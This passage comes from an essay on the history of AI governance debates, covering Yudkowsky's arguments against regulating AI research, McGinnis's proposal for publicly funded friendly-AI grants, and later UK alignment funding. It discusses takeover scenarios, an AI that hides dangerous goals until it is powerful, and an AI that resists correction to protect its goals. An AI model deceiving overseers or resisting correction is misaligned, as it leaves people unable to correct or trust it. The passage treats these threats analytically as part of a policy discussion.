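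The result also bears on proposals to make advanced machines safe by having them obey the law. Fifty-two people did not produce consistent programs for a rule that is just a number on a sign, and a standard such as "take reasonable care" would be much harder to program consistently.

### The problems robot law put off

Early robot law scholars knew about the more dramatic questions and said they were leaving them aside. Calo cited Lehman-Wilzig, Solum and McGinnis together in a footnote, praised them, and wrote that legal responsibility for autonomous agents and robot rights were not his focus. Darling thought human-like robots were premature as a legal subject. Richards and Smart began by saying that they did not mean the robots were coming in the apocalyptic sense of the *Terminator* films. Millar and Kerr described the robot that runs amok as a common theme in fiction but not their main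 concern.

There were good reasons for this. Factory robots had already killed people, armies were using thousands of robots, and surgical robots had been involved in injuries to patients. A lawyer who wrote about these machines could examine an accident, read the cases and ask an engineer, perhaps one in the same room, whether a safer design was possible. University of Miami's *We Robot 2012 Conference arrives at Miami Law* quotes Froomkin's hope of starting a conversation between "people who make the robots and those who make the rules". Nobody could have had a similar conversation about designing an AGI, because nobody knew how to build one.

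The emphasis on bodies is harder to defend. Calo described a robot as a machine with sensors, a processor and parts that let it act on the outside world, and he limited his article to standalone machines. That limit made sense for an article about physical injuries, but if applied to the whole field, it would exclude Solum's trustee and Anna's purchasing program, which raise many of the same problems about unpredictable behaviour and divided responsibility. It would also exclude most of what the AGI-risk writers feared, since a program can do a great deal of harm over the internet without a body.

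We Robot later moved beyond this boundary. For its fourteenth annual conference, in Berlin in April 2026, We Robot (2025) invited work on artificial intelligence as well as robotics. We Robot (2026) included agentic AI among its announced themes, meaning software that carries out tasks on its own, much like Anna's program. Calo, Darling and Froomkin were on the programme committee, and Richards returned as a discussant. The Institute for Ethics in AI will host the 2027 conference in Oxford, according to the institute's *We Robot 2027*.

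## The Singularity Institute's case against regulating AI research (2001 to 2010)

The lawyers who met in Miami in 2012 left catastrophic AI aside. The Singularity Institute had worried about it for more than a decade by then, and had decided early on that governments should not regulate AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, gave the reasons in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length document about how to design an AI that would want to treat people well. The policy chapter comes near the end and takes up about a dozen pages. (It is chapter 6 of the PDF, but writers of the time cite the web version, where it was section 4.)

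Yudkowsky started from the claim that society never stands still. He thought somebody would build each of the powerful new technologies, so people could only influence which came first and who built it. He also thought fear made people choose badly. For example, one plan might carry a 20 per cent risk of human extinction, while another has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding the danger completely and a 95 per cent chance of leading to a 90 per cent risk. A frightened person may prefer the second plan because it offers some hope of escape, although its total risk is 85.5 per cent.

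The arithmetic is right, but Yudkowsky made up the figures to illustrate his point, and the result depends on them. If a failed ban on AI raises the risk from 20 to 90 per cent, the ban is worth trying only if it has at least a 78 per cent chance of success. If a failed ban raises the risk only to 25 per cent, a one in five chance is enough. Much of the case against a ban therefore depends on how much damage a failed one would do.

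### Why friendly AI should come early

Yudkowsky considered how fast friendly AI, other technologies, computing power, unfriendly AI and public awareness should progress relative to one another.

Apart from AI, the technology that most concerned him was nanotechnology. A friendly AI could help people build defences against dangerous nanotechnology and refuse to work on weapons, but he thought safe nanotechnology would do less to reduce the risk from AI. He therefore wanted AI first, regardless of which was more dangerous. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology 30 per cent, but a friendly AI would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 5 per cent. If AI comes first, humanity has a 57 per cent chance of surviving both (0.6 × 0.95). If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6). This is a good argument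 if both technologies are coming anyway, but it gives no reason to hurry if people could delay both.

The comparison with computing power is more original. In 2001 a single chip could perform about a billion operations per second, and that number doubled every couple of years. Yudkowsky expected faster computers to make AI easier to build, because brute force can partly replace understanding, but he did not expect them to make it easier to build a friendly AI, which he thought required insight. In his account, the intelligence needed to build an AI slowly falls until the best research team has enough. If this happens while computers are fairly slow, the builders have to be brilliant and can probably work out how to make the AI friendly. If it happens later, any good programmer might be able to build an AI, and eventually someone might build one by accident.

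Yudkowsky concluded that friendly AI should arrive soon after AI became possible. But theories can improve with time, just as computers can, and he expected to improve his own. If a government stopped people from building AI for ten years but let theorists keep working, the eventual builders might be better prepared. He assumed that any attempt to slow AI would also hurt work on making it friendly, which is plausible for a general ban but not for every rule.

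He thought a careless project would have little advantage over a careful one, because making an AI friendly would take less than a tenth of the programming needed for everything else. If building an AI takes 200 years of one programmer's work, a careful team of 20 programmers would need ten years to build it and one more to make it friendly. A careless rival with ten programmers would need 20 years, but one with 20 programmers would finish a year before the careful team.

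The extra work therefore matters little if there are only a few, very unequal projects, but it matters a lot in a close race. Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. He thought that with enormous computing power, making an AI friendly might be most of the work, and that humanity might then survive ten leading projects competing with each other, but not a hundred.

He wanted the public to approve of AI, since approval would make it arrive sooner and help non-profit projects raise money. Disapproval would slow AI research while computers kept improving, and friendly AI would share the bad reputation of AI in general. He thought the most likely cause of disapproval was a panic, which would also produce bad laws.

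### Regulation, relinquishment and selective support

Yudkowsky opposed regulation because he expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who were also the people most likely to make an AI friendly. A committee, or Congress, would enforce whatever sounded plausible to its members. Most of the proposals he had heard resembled the laws in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbid robots to harm or disobey people. He thought such restraints missed the point, because if an AI no longer wanted to be friendly, its designers had already failed.

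He argued that a review board of eminent scientists would do some good only if at least one leading project understood less about friendly AI than the board did. Even then, he thought, the board might do more harm than good by forcing its ideas on everyone else. But he also believed that a single careless project could kill everybody, so stopping that project might justify a great deal of inconvenience for the others.

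Yudkowsky's objection about enforcement is stronger. The Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, had recommended that devices able to copy themselves encrypt their blueprints, so that any copying error would scramble them. An inspector can check whether a device does this, but can't easily check whether an AI's programmers have been honest with themselves about what they are teaching it. Yudkowsky compared a rule requiring such honesty to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into parts that people can understand and change separately. A programmer who doesn't grasp the idea will write code that only looks modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a friendly AI and also let a court check compliance.

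He may well have been right, and Scherer later made a similar point, that AI's opacity makes it hard to regulate. But showing that regulation would be imperfect doesn't show that it would be a mistake, because few safety laws guarantee safety. Regulators who review drug trials still approve some medicines that turn out to be harmful, but the reviews are useful because there would be more such medicines without them.

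Yudkowsky also gave a minus sign to relinquishment, the proposal to give up dangerous technologies. People who oppose cloning might be satisfied if it stayed rare, but he thought that AI could change everything if anyone built it even once. Bill Joy had written that "we" must give up the dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that there was no such "we". The United States and most other countries might ban AI, but computers would keep improving until a country outside the ban could build an AI, then a small group, and finally a lone hacker. He suggested that anyone hoping to stop progress in computing should first get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

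Like Kurzweil a year earlier, Yudkowsky expected a ban to leave the work to less responsible people. He added that a ban would end open academic discussion of friendly AI.

Yudkowsky gave a plus sign to "selective support", which means trying to speed up a technology you favor. Its main attraction is that it can start small, since a research project can use its first donation, while a campaign for a law achieves little until it has enough votes. The Institute was already doing this by running its own friendly AI project, persuading other projects to take the problem seriously and distributing *Creating Friendly AI*.

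Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the Institute's guidelines ignored politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing billions of dollars, and that the companies and governments that owned them would make the AIs pursue profit or power, whatever the researchers wanted. He thought only a public movement and a regulatory agency could prevent this. Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that the real danger was an accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it fair ones. Someone without that knowledge might destroy the world by mistake, and he knew of no guidelines that would make their project safe. He conceded that ordinary politics might be suitable for AIs that could not rapidly improve themselves,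 and the Institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation.

### Local and majoritarian strategies

Yudkowsky's exchange with Hibbard depended heavily on what kind of AI each expected. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) made this clearer by sorting strategies by how many people have to cooperate.

| Strategy | Who has to act | When it could work for AI |
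|---|---|---|
| Local | One group with enough talent and money | One friendly AI is enough to protect people from unfriendly ones |
| Majoritarian | Most voters, legislators, researchers or countries | No single AI can cause a global catastrophe, and the friendly majority can contain the rest |
| Unanimous | Everyone | Only if nobody ever builds a dangerous AI |

He preferred local strategies because they are usually easier. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but changing the politics of the whole world is much harder. Speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, slowing down a bad one is a majoritarian strategy, and stopping it completely usually requires everyone's cooperation. This argument gave a more general reason for the plus and minus signs of 2001.

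In 2008 Yudkowsky gave the law a larger role than he had in 2001, when he found almost nothing good to say about legislation. He wrote that if no single AI could do catastrophic damage, legislators could require researchers to publish their plans for making AI friendly, or punish those whose AIs caused harm. Such laws would not prevent every mistake, but they might ensure that most AIs were friendly, and that could be enough. His main objection was that there would probably not be time for these laws to work.

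He expected a "first-mover effect", in which the first AI to pass some threshold determines what happens to everyone. This assumes that the first such AI could wipe out humanity if it were unfriendly, and that a friendly one could stop dangerous AIs from appearing or protect people in some other way. In one of his examples, an AI develops advanced nanotechnology a few hours before its rival and uses the time to shut the rival down. In another, the first AI takes over the internet and keeps every other AI from using it.

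He expected sudden progress partly because self-improvement has a tipping point. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement produces about 1,667 in total before the process dies out. If each leads to 1.0006, the process can keep growing until something else stops it. A tiny change in the AI could therefore turn a process that dies out into one that keeps growing. The example shows that a jump is possible, but nobody knew which side of the tipping point a real AI would be on, or whether later improvements would get harder to find.

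Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review of the book in which the chapter appeared, called some of Yudkowsky's claims about speed implausible but noted that his argument hardly needed them, since it requires only that being first is a large advantage. This defence is fair, because an AI that took two years to gain control of the world could still be a first mover if nobody else caught up in that time.

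Yudkowsky also described a scenario he thought unlikely, in which any single AI could destroy humanity but none could stop people from building more. He compared it to dealing cards until the ace of clubs comes up. If each new AI had a 1 per cent chance of being lethal, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63 per cent after a hundred AIs and more than 99 per cent after five hundred. Laws that prevented most mistakes would only delay the disaster.

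Yudkowsky admitted he could not calculate how likely a sudden jump was, but thought it safer to prepare for one. An AI designed to stay friendly while it rapidly improves itself should also be safe if it improves slowly, just as a bridge designed for trucks will also carry cars. If no jump came, the Institute could switch to making the majority of AIs friendly.

Waiting to see whether AI improves suddenly works for engineering but less well for politics. Yudkowsky himself said that a majoritarian strategy needs decades, so campaigners who wait before asking for laws may start decades too late.

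### The difficulty of enforcing a treaty

The Institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) made a shorter argument about international controls. It mentioned Joy's wish for global restrictions but argued that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce, because AI would offer enormous benefits, such as curing diseases, and would give an advantage to whoever had it.

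Any country that secretly continued AI research might gain a lead over the others, and each would have to worry that another was already cheating. But countries that sign weapons treaties face cheating too. The paper did not discuss what inspectors might look for, or whether a treaty among the few countries with the best computers would be easier to enforce than a worldwide one.

The claim was also milder than in 2001, when Yudkowsky considered relinquishment practically impossible. The 2010 paper listed international cooperation on AI as a subject worth studying, along with ways to avoid an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety might win. The advantage of cheating makes such a race likely, so it is also a reason to want a treaty.

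Progress on friendly AI might make regulation easier. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped that experts could learn what an AI was trying to do by examining its code, much as someone might inspect the chess computer Deep Blue and find that it searches for winning positions. If experts could do this reliably, some of them could work for a regulator, which would answer much of the 2001 objection that the law could not tell a friendly AI from an imitation. Yudkowsky and colleagues also warned that a dangerous AI might pretend to be harmless until it was powerful, so watching how an AI behaves would not be enough until experts could reliably identify its goals from its code.

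### If a small team does not get there first

Some of the Institute's argument works only if a small, clever team builds AGI before its richer rivals do, most clearly the advice to leave the problem to the best researchers. Yudkowsky conceded in 2001 that if money mattered much more than talent, safety would depend on how many people in the field understood and accepted the theory of friendly AI. Every large project would then have to be careful, and laws are an obvious way to put pressure on the reluctant ones. Hibbard's guess about ownership has proved more accurate, since by 2026 the most capable AIs came from large companies that could afford very expensive data centres.

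Even if talent matters most, talented researchers may not care about safety. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky complained that the AI field still did not regard friendliness as part of the problem. His complaint is evidence against relying on the brightest researchers to address friendliness unprompted.

The plan to build one friendly AI and let it protect everyone also depends on the first-mover effect. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single project could gain a large enough lead for this. Hanson expected improvements to come from many places and spread between competitors, as they usually do in the economy. If he was right, a careful team that finished first would not have the power to protect people from everyone else's AIs, so other projects would need to be careful too.

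The first-mover effect can also be an argument for regulation. If one team's first attempt will decide the future of humanity, everyone else has a strong interest in checking its work beforehand, since nobody will be able to sue afterwards. Yudkowsky answered that the inspectors would understand less than the team. But the Institute's donors and the general public would probably understand less too, so they would have to trust the team's own assessment.

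Other parts of the argument do not depend on who builds AGI first. A worldwide ban would be extremely difficult to enforce against either a small team or a large government, especially if AGI could run on ordinary computers rather than huge machines that inspectors could find. Legislators might also require the wrong safety features even if dozens of companies built AGI in the same year. These are good reasons to be wary of total bans and detailed design rules, but they are weak objections to requiring companies to report what they are doing or pay for the harm they cause.

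Selective support also makes sense without a small team in the lead, as long as the eventual builders use the research. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky still described the mission as "just go do it", in response to civilisation's failure to handle the problem. But he did not think more money would always help. In the 2008 chapter, he warned that if a large foundation suddenly offered grants for friendly AI, thousands of scientists would rewrite their existing proposals to sound relevant. That would be a problem for McGinnis, who wanted the government to provide the money.

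## McGinnis's case for funding friendly AI instead of regulating it (2010)

McGinnis wanted the United States to fund civilian research into what the Singularity Institute called friendly AI, meaning AI that would not endanger people, and to avoid banning or heavily regulating AI research. He had been a deputy assistant attorney general from 1987 to 1991, according to his biography on the Modern CTO Podcast. *Accelerating AI* responded to two 2009 *New York Times* articles, one about machines surpassing human intelligence and the other about the growing power of computers in war. McGinnis thought both fears were exaggerated and might lead to bad laws.

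### Three premises for strong AI

McGinnis thought strong AI was plausible enough for lawyers to plan for, though he did not claim to prove that it was coming. He thought its arrival depended on three premises.

The first is functionalism, the view that thinking does not depend on what the thinker is made of. A sum can be done with a pencil, an abacus or a calculator, and functionalists believe that thought in general can also be carried out in different materials. Searle's Chinese room was the best-known objection. McGinnis replied, citing Dennett, that the man in the room does not understand Chinese but the man and his instructions together do. He did not discuss Searle's earlier answer to this argument, that the man could memorise the instructions and still not understand Chinese. Who is right hardly matters for policy, because a program that designs a deadly virus is just as dangerous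 if it understands nothing.

The second premise is that computers will become powerful enough. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. McGinnis expected computers to be a million times more powerful in thirty years, which assumes that power doubles every eighteen months throughout. If it doubled every two years, the increase would be only about 33,000 times.

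McGinnis also repeated Kurzweil's forecast that computer hardware would match the human brain between 2025 and 2030, and he thought this would happen by the middle of the century even if progress slowed. The highest estimate Sotala and Yampolskiy cited for the brain's computing power was 10¹⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁸ in 2022, so on that measure the forecast was slightly too cautious, although the units are hard to compare.

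McGinnis had the least evidence for the third premise, that programmers will write the software. He argued that AI naturally starts with formal, predictable tasks such as chess and moves on to messier ones such as driving. That describes the progress so far but does not show that it will continue. In an interview with Legal Talk Network (2016), he added the example of Watson's victory at *Jeopardy!*, which required a computer to handle ordinary language.

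### Malevolence and indifference

McGinnis argues that people who fear AI will try to replace humanity are projecting human motives onto machines. Humans and other animals put themselves and their relatives first because ancestors who did so left more descendants. An AI has no such ancestors, so it won't necessarily want power or resent being told what to do.

McGinnis acknowledged that an AI might develop a will to power if researchers created it through a tournament in which each version has to defeat the others, or that such a drive might emerge unexpectedly from some other line of research. A few years later, Google used a similar kind of competition to train AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go partly by playing against earlier versions of itself. AlphaGo showed no sign of seeking power, but it had learned only to play Go.

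McGinnis thought indifference was a greater problem than malevolence but "much more easily cured", because programmers can make an AI take human values into account.

It is hard to tell an AI everything it should consider. Suppose an AI has to choose between two routes for a motorway, one of which costs $40 million less but goes through a village cemetery. Its programmers have told it to consider cost, travel time and noise, but didn't think to include graves, so it chooses the route through the cemetery. The programmers can fix this once someone complains. But a very powerful AI could behave much like a malevolent one even if it were only indifferent. It might do irreversible damage before anyone finds the omission, and it might resist correction, since changing its goals would make its present ones harder to achieve.

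McGinnis cited *Creating Friendly AI* for the claim that programmers could make an AI friendly. But the same document warned that this might require a much deeper understanding than building an AI does. McGinnis said he was setting aside the details of how to make an AI friendly. That is reasonable in a short legal essay, but it left him little basis for calling the problem easy.

### Research in a garage

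McGinnis agreed with the Institute that relinquishment would fail, mainly because of problems with enforcement. If only the United States gave up AI research, other countries would have more reason to pursue it, because they could gain a military advantage over the strongest power. McGinnis thought the whole world would lose, since he regarded the United States as the main guarantor of peace, but his point about incentives doesn't depend on that view.

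McGinnis also thought a treaty would fail. He cited Iran and North Korea to show how hard it is to make countries give up nuclear arms, and he argued that AI would be much harder to control. A nuclear bomb requires a few known technologies and a large industrial plant. There are many possible routes to strong AI, and colleges could afford the research. He wrote that people could even do the research "in a garage", so a government might be unable to enforce a ban against its own residents.

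The nuclear comparison is less discouraging than McGinnis made it sound. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is one reason, so an agreement that a few countries evade can still be useful.

McGinnis had even less faith in Joy's oath for scientists. He expected many scientists to refuse it because they did not share Joy's fears. Governments would not let their military researchers keep it, and private companies would offer other scientists good money to break it. Even sincere scientists would not know how to comply, because they cannot predict which discoveries will advance AI. This last objection was a good one, as engineers who designed graphics chips for video games, for example, turned out to be helping AI researchers.

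McGinnis's remark about the garage was almost literally true two years after his essay. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, used two of these graphics cards in his bedroom to train an image-recognition program. It beat its competitors by such a wide margin that much of the field adopted its methods.

By 2026 this was true of only some AI research. Companies were training the most capable AIs in data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the largest centres used as much electricity as a city. Inspectors can find such buildings and trace who bought the chips, which only a few companies can make. McGinnis had limited his claim about enforcement to "current levels of technology", so he did not rule out such a change.

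Inspectors would still have trouble telling what the computers were doing, because developers can train an AI with dangerous abilities on the same chips as a harmless one. Somebody might also discover a method that needs far fewer chips, or modify a powerful AI that a company has published. A treaty on the largest training projects is more practical than it was in 2010, but it could not cover every dangerous project, and countries would still have a military reason to cheat.

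### Robots at war

McGinnis thought robots might make war less destructive. Chemical and biological weapons would become less useful because they do not work on robots. Soldiers often kill to protect themselves, so an army that risked only robots could use stun guns instead. He saw a further benefit in the advantage robots would give advanced countries, particularly the United States, which was already using Predator drones to kill terrorists without a large ground war.

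The argument about self-protection bears on the law of war, which forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. If a sniper in a block of flats is shooting at ten soldiers, their commander may have a case for firing a shell at his window, even if the blast could injure a neighbour. The case is much weaker if the sniper is shooting at ten robots.

These benefits are clearest when only one side has robots. In Ukraine both sides have killed many soldiers with huge numbers of drones, mostly flown by human pilots. McGinnis also did not consider that a government might be more willing to start a war if it risked only machines.

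McGinnis recognized that military AI might conflict with the aim of making AI friendly. He answered that the United States would have strong reasons to restrain its own weapons, and that people could trust it and other advanced countries to do so more than less advanced ones. A 2026 dispute, which former White House adviser Dean Ball described to Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, gives some reason for doubt. The AI company Anthropic had a contract with the Department of Defense that restricted the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that select and kill people without human involvement. An official decided that the contract's restrictions were too onerous. When Anthropic would not give up these two, the department, by then called the Department of War, designated its AI a supply chain risk, which barred military contractors from using it for at least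 some of their work.

The department may have wanted to set its own limits rather than have none. But in this case a company imposed the limits and the government tried to remove them, contrary to what McGinnis led his readers to expect.

### AI as an adviser

McGinnis's second reason for funding AI was that it could help people judge other new technologies. His example was climate change. In the 1890s the chemist Svante Arrhenius (a Swede, though McGinnis calls him Swiss) suggested that human activity could warm the planet, but a scientist who repeated the idea in the 1930s still seemed eccentric. Nanotechnology and biotechnology might produce dangers much faster than engines did, and McGinnis hoped AI would give early warning of them.

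He expected computers to find possible explanations in the data, not just test those researchers had thought of, and to compare how well the evidence supported each one. They could also run simulations with slightly different data. Suppose an analyst maps who talks to whom in a criminal gang, but a tenth of the links may be wrong. A computer can repeat the analysis a thousand times, changing a random tenth of the links each time, to show whether the same people come out as leaders.

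Better analysis could also calm false fears that might lead people to reject a useful technology, and it could help a government decide whether to spend more on preparing for earthquakes or asteroids. McGinnis compared society to the American military, which was collecting more video from its drones than it could examine.

McGinnis expected computers to generate testable hypotheses by 2020. In a narrow sense they already had, since British researchers reported in 2009 that their robot Adam had proposed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in experiments. His example of climate change supports his case less well. Scientists had publicised strong evidence of warming by the 1990s, and governments still did little for years, so a lack of analysis was not the main obstacle by then. He accepted that ideological disputes would continue, but hoped that more facts would discourage extreme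 claims.

This argument also does not require strong AI, since McGinnis himself said that AI could be useful here without exceeding human intelligence. A government could therefore get many of the benefits by funding better climate models and disease forecasts. An AI adviser would be least useful for judging whether AI itself is dangerous, because someone who does not trust the AI has little reason to believe its reassurance.

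### Peer-reviewed grants

McGinnis proposed funding friendly AI through a programme modelled on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American agency for medical research. Scientists send the NIH proposals, panels of other scientists assess them, and the agency funds the best ones. In McGinnis's version, computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advance AI and include suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and cheap, and the government could expand it once it was shown to work.

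McGinnis preferred grants to fixed requirements because the government did not know what to require and lacked even a clear definition of a finished friendly AI. He thought this ignorance might also rule out a prize, which works best when the goal is difficult but feasible and an impartial judge can measure success. In 1714, for example, the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree, and anyone could test a method by sailing to a port whose position was known. There is no comparable test for whether an AI is friendly, since an AI that behaves well for a year may not yet have met the situation in which it would behave badly.

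Officials can award a grant for a promising attempt without first defining success. They would need a definition eventually, because McGinnis wanted to expand the programme only after it had made progress towards friendly AI, and they would have trouble judging that progress if they could not say what a friendly AI is.

### The Institute's "hands-off approach"

In footnote 60, McGinnis agreed with the Singularity Institute that relinquishment was infeasible, but wrote that the Institute "seems to suggest a hands-off approach by the government". He thought friendly AI needed government support to get ahead of less friendly versions.

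McGinnis's footnote cites the sections of *Creating Friendly AI* that argue against regulation and relinquishment. The footnote is accurate about regulation but omits the Institute's alternative, selective support for friendly AI, which the next section recommends. McGinnis and the Institute both wanted to promote friendly AI, but the Institute relied on its own efforts and its donors, and its section on selective support does not mention government.

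Public grants would fit the idea of selective support, but not the Institute's distrust of committees. A grant panel can fund several rival theories at once, which avoids some of the danger of forcing one theory on everyone. But if the reviewers all favour the same theory, they may fund little else.

### What reviewers need to know

McGinnis's point about official ignorance is a stronger argument against design rules than against grants, because a mistaken rule does more harm than a mistaken grant. Suppose experts have proposed twenty ways to make AI safe, only one of them works, and nobody knows which. If a government makes one of them compulsory, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will force every company to use a method that fails. It could instead fund all twenty, which would waste most of the money but still support the one that works.

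Britain has tried something close to his proposal. The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funds research on making AI do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, charities and companies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* later put the total available for research at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

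More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen applicants. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the first stage assessed whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce usable results, and whether the team could deliver them. A research sponsor then spent four weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its plan, and a panel without the sponsors judged the final version. Grants were typically between £50,000 and £1 million. DIGIT also reported up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, which can matter as much as cash to a university team without its own data centre.

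An earlier British programme, which funded research on what happens when AI spreads through society, was even more like the NIH. More than 150 outside reviewers reduced over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the UK AI Security Institute chose 20. Each received up to £200,000, according to *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026).

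These programmes show that McGinnis was right that reviewers can judge whether a plan is feasible and new without agreeing on a definition of friendly AI. One funded project uses economists' theories of incentives to study how to control AI, and another tries to make the results of training easier to predict. Officials can fund such projects without knowing which approach will work.

The programmes do not yet show that the grants make AI safer. At the end of each project, the British institute checks whether the team did what it agreed to do. A team could pass with a good paper about a method that fails on more powerful AIs. McGinnis's condition for expanding his programme would be much harder to meet.

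The programme also gives AI companies some influence over which research is funded. Each funder may score the applications by its own criteria, and the funders include OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies know their AIs well and may spot a useless proposal quickly, but they also have an interest in avoiding research that would make their products look dangerous. It would be better if reviewers with no stake in the companies made the final choice.

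### Whether acceleration makes AI safer

McGinnis wanted to fund projects that would both advance AI and make it safer. He hoped friendly AI would keep a lead in computing power and help people guard against AI that wasn't friendly. The plan's success depends on whether the money speeds up safety research more than it speeds up work on AI's capabilities.

Suppose researchers are 20 years from building AGI and 18 years from knowing how to make it safe. Grants speed up the work on AGI by a third, so that it takes 15 years, and the work on safety by an eighth, so that it takes 16. People would then learn how to make AGI safe a year after it arrived, instead of two years before. If the government instead spent the money only on safety and sped up that work by half, the safety work would take 12 years. The British programme is closer to this second approach, since it pays for research on preventing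 harm from AI rather than for more capable AI in general.

McGinnis could reply that the best safety research requires working on advanced AI, and that the government cannot separate the two. This is partly true, because researchers cannot test a safety method on an AI that does not exist. But it supports giving safety researchers access to the most advanced AIs, and does not require the government to help build them faster.

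His argument about the garage also weakens his own proposal, because a modest grant programme will not give friendly AI much of a lead if anyone can build AGI in a garage. If a thousand small teams have equal chances of finishing first and grants persuade a hundred of them to be careful, there is still a 90 per cent chance that one of the others wins. If only five companies can afford to build AGI, it is much easier to make sure that every leading project is careful, but regulators can also inspect them much more easily. The case for grants over regulation is strongest in between, when projects are cheap enough to hide but public money can still determine which one wins.

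McGinnis returned to the subject in 2017, after Elon Musk had asked American governors to regulate AI. His essay *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in the online magazine Law & Liberty, repeats the call for friendly AI grants and adds a warning about China, which it describes as having more data and perhaps more researchers. It recommends green cards (US permanent residence), after security checks, for people with doctorates and for students accepted to doctoral programmes in computer science.

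McGinnis also claims that malevolent AI is more likely to come from less free societies, where researchers face less criticism. Public criticism probably makes some researchers more careful, but only if outsiders know what the researchers are doing. Without a regulation requiring companies to disclose their safety plans, a company racing against a foreign rival has good reasons to keep its work secret.

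### Licences and lighter rules

Governments often fund and regulate the same research. Since 1976, laboratories that take NIH money for work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources, have had to follow the NIH's safety guidelines. If the research leads to a medicine, the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell it. A friendly AI programme could similarly require the people it funds to report accidents and limit access to dangerous programs.

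McGinnis came close to this idea in footnote 59, where he suggested that regulators in general should consider using peer review for technical questions that officials cannot reduce to rules. If a panel of scientists can tell which AI projects seeking funding have suitable safeguards, a similar panel could review a company's safeguards before it trains a powerful AI. The second panel would have a harder job, because its mistakes could stop useful work or let a disaster happen. Even so, McGinnis cannot reject such reviews merely because officials lack expertise.

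His case was strongest against licensing, which Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* opposed in 2023 after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Congress that AI companies should need a licence for large-scale projects. The essay warned that investors would avoid companies that might not get a licence, and that established companies such as OpenAI would handle the paperwork better than new competitors.

McGinnis also argued that officials would be too cautious. An official who approves a harmful AI will face public anger, but few people will blame an official who rejects a useful one, because they will never know what they missed. Detailed rules would soon be out of date, while a vague standard such as "safe" would leave companies guessing what officials would allow. These are real problems with licensing, although courts routinely apply vague standards such as "reasonable care", and companies learn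 from earlier decisions what those standards mean.

The essay still proposed applying existing privacy law to AI and making owners liable for discrimination by their AIs. It also expressed hope that companies would agree on good practices and that AIs would detect disinformation written by other AIs. It did not repeat the call for friendly AI grants, so its positive case for safety rested mainly on the companies.

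Other rules require less knowledge than a licence does. Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Hibbard answered that he wanted regulation because AI would probably be unsafe without it, but he did not name a rule.

Legislators have since given AI developers specific duties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose AIs to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A California law of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety plans. A court can check whether a company published a plan without deciding whether its AI is friendly. The plan may be bad, but publishing it lets outsiders criticise it, and McGinnis was counting on such criticism in free societies.

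Opinion among the AGI-risk writers had also shifted. The version of Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey that Yampolskiy (2015) posted lists regulation among the most promising medium-term proposals.

American politicians were still arguing about whether to regulate AI in 2026. Some of the pressure for rules came from the right, where McGinnis might have expected allies. Nicastro (2026), for example, called the need for a political response increasingly urgent in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* In December 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author defended the states' freedom to experiment with AI rules. Hours later, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation, as Schneier and Sanders (2025) noted in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*. A president cannot, however, repeal a state's laws by order. After the November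 2026 elections, Londono (2026) thought that members of the new Congress wanted heavy regulation but would have to get it past a president who preferred a light touch (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

### When to regulate

The 2023 essay in Law & Liberty was more dismissive of the risk from an indifferent AI than McGinnis had been in 2010. It questioned how a superintelligent AI could blunder into wiping out humanity, since it would have to be ignorant of what it was doing. But an AI can understand what people want without trying to achieve it. A good tax adviser knows what legislators meant a rule to do, and uses that knowledge to help her client avoid it. An indifferent AI might likewise know that people would object to its plan and carry it out anyway.

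McGinnis also argued that any threat to humanity's existence was not imminent. Officials could not yet know what would cause it, so he thought they would regulate better when it was closer and better understood. This is sensible advice about detailed rules, since a safety code written in 2010 would have contained little that applied to the AIs of 2026.

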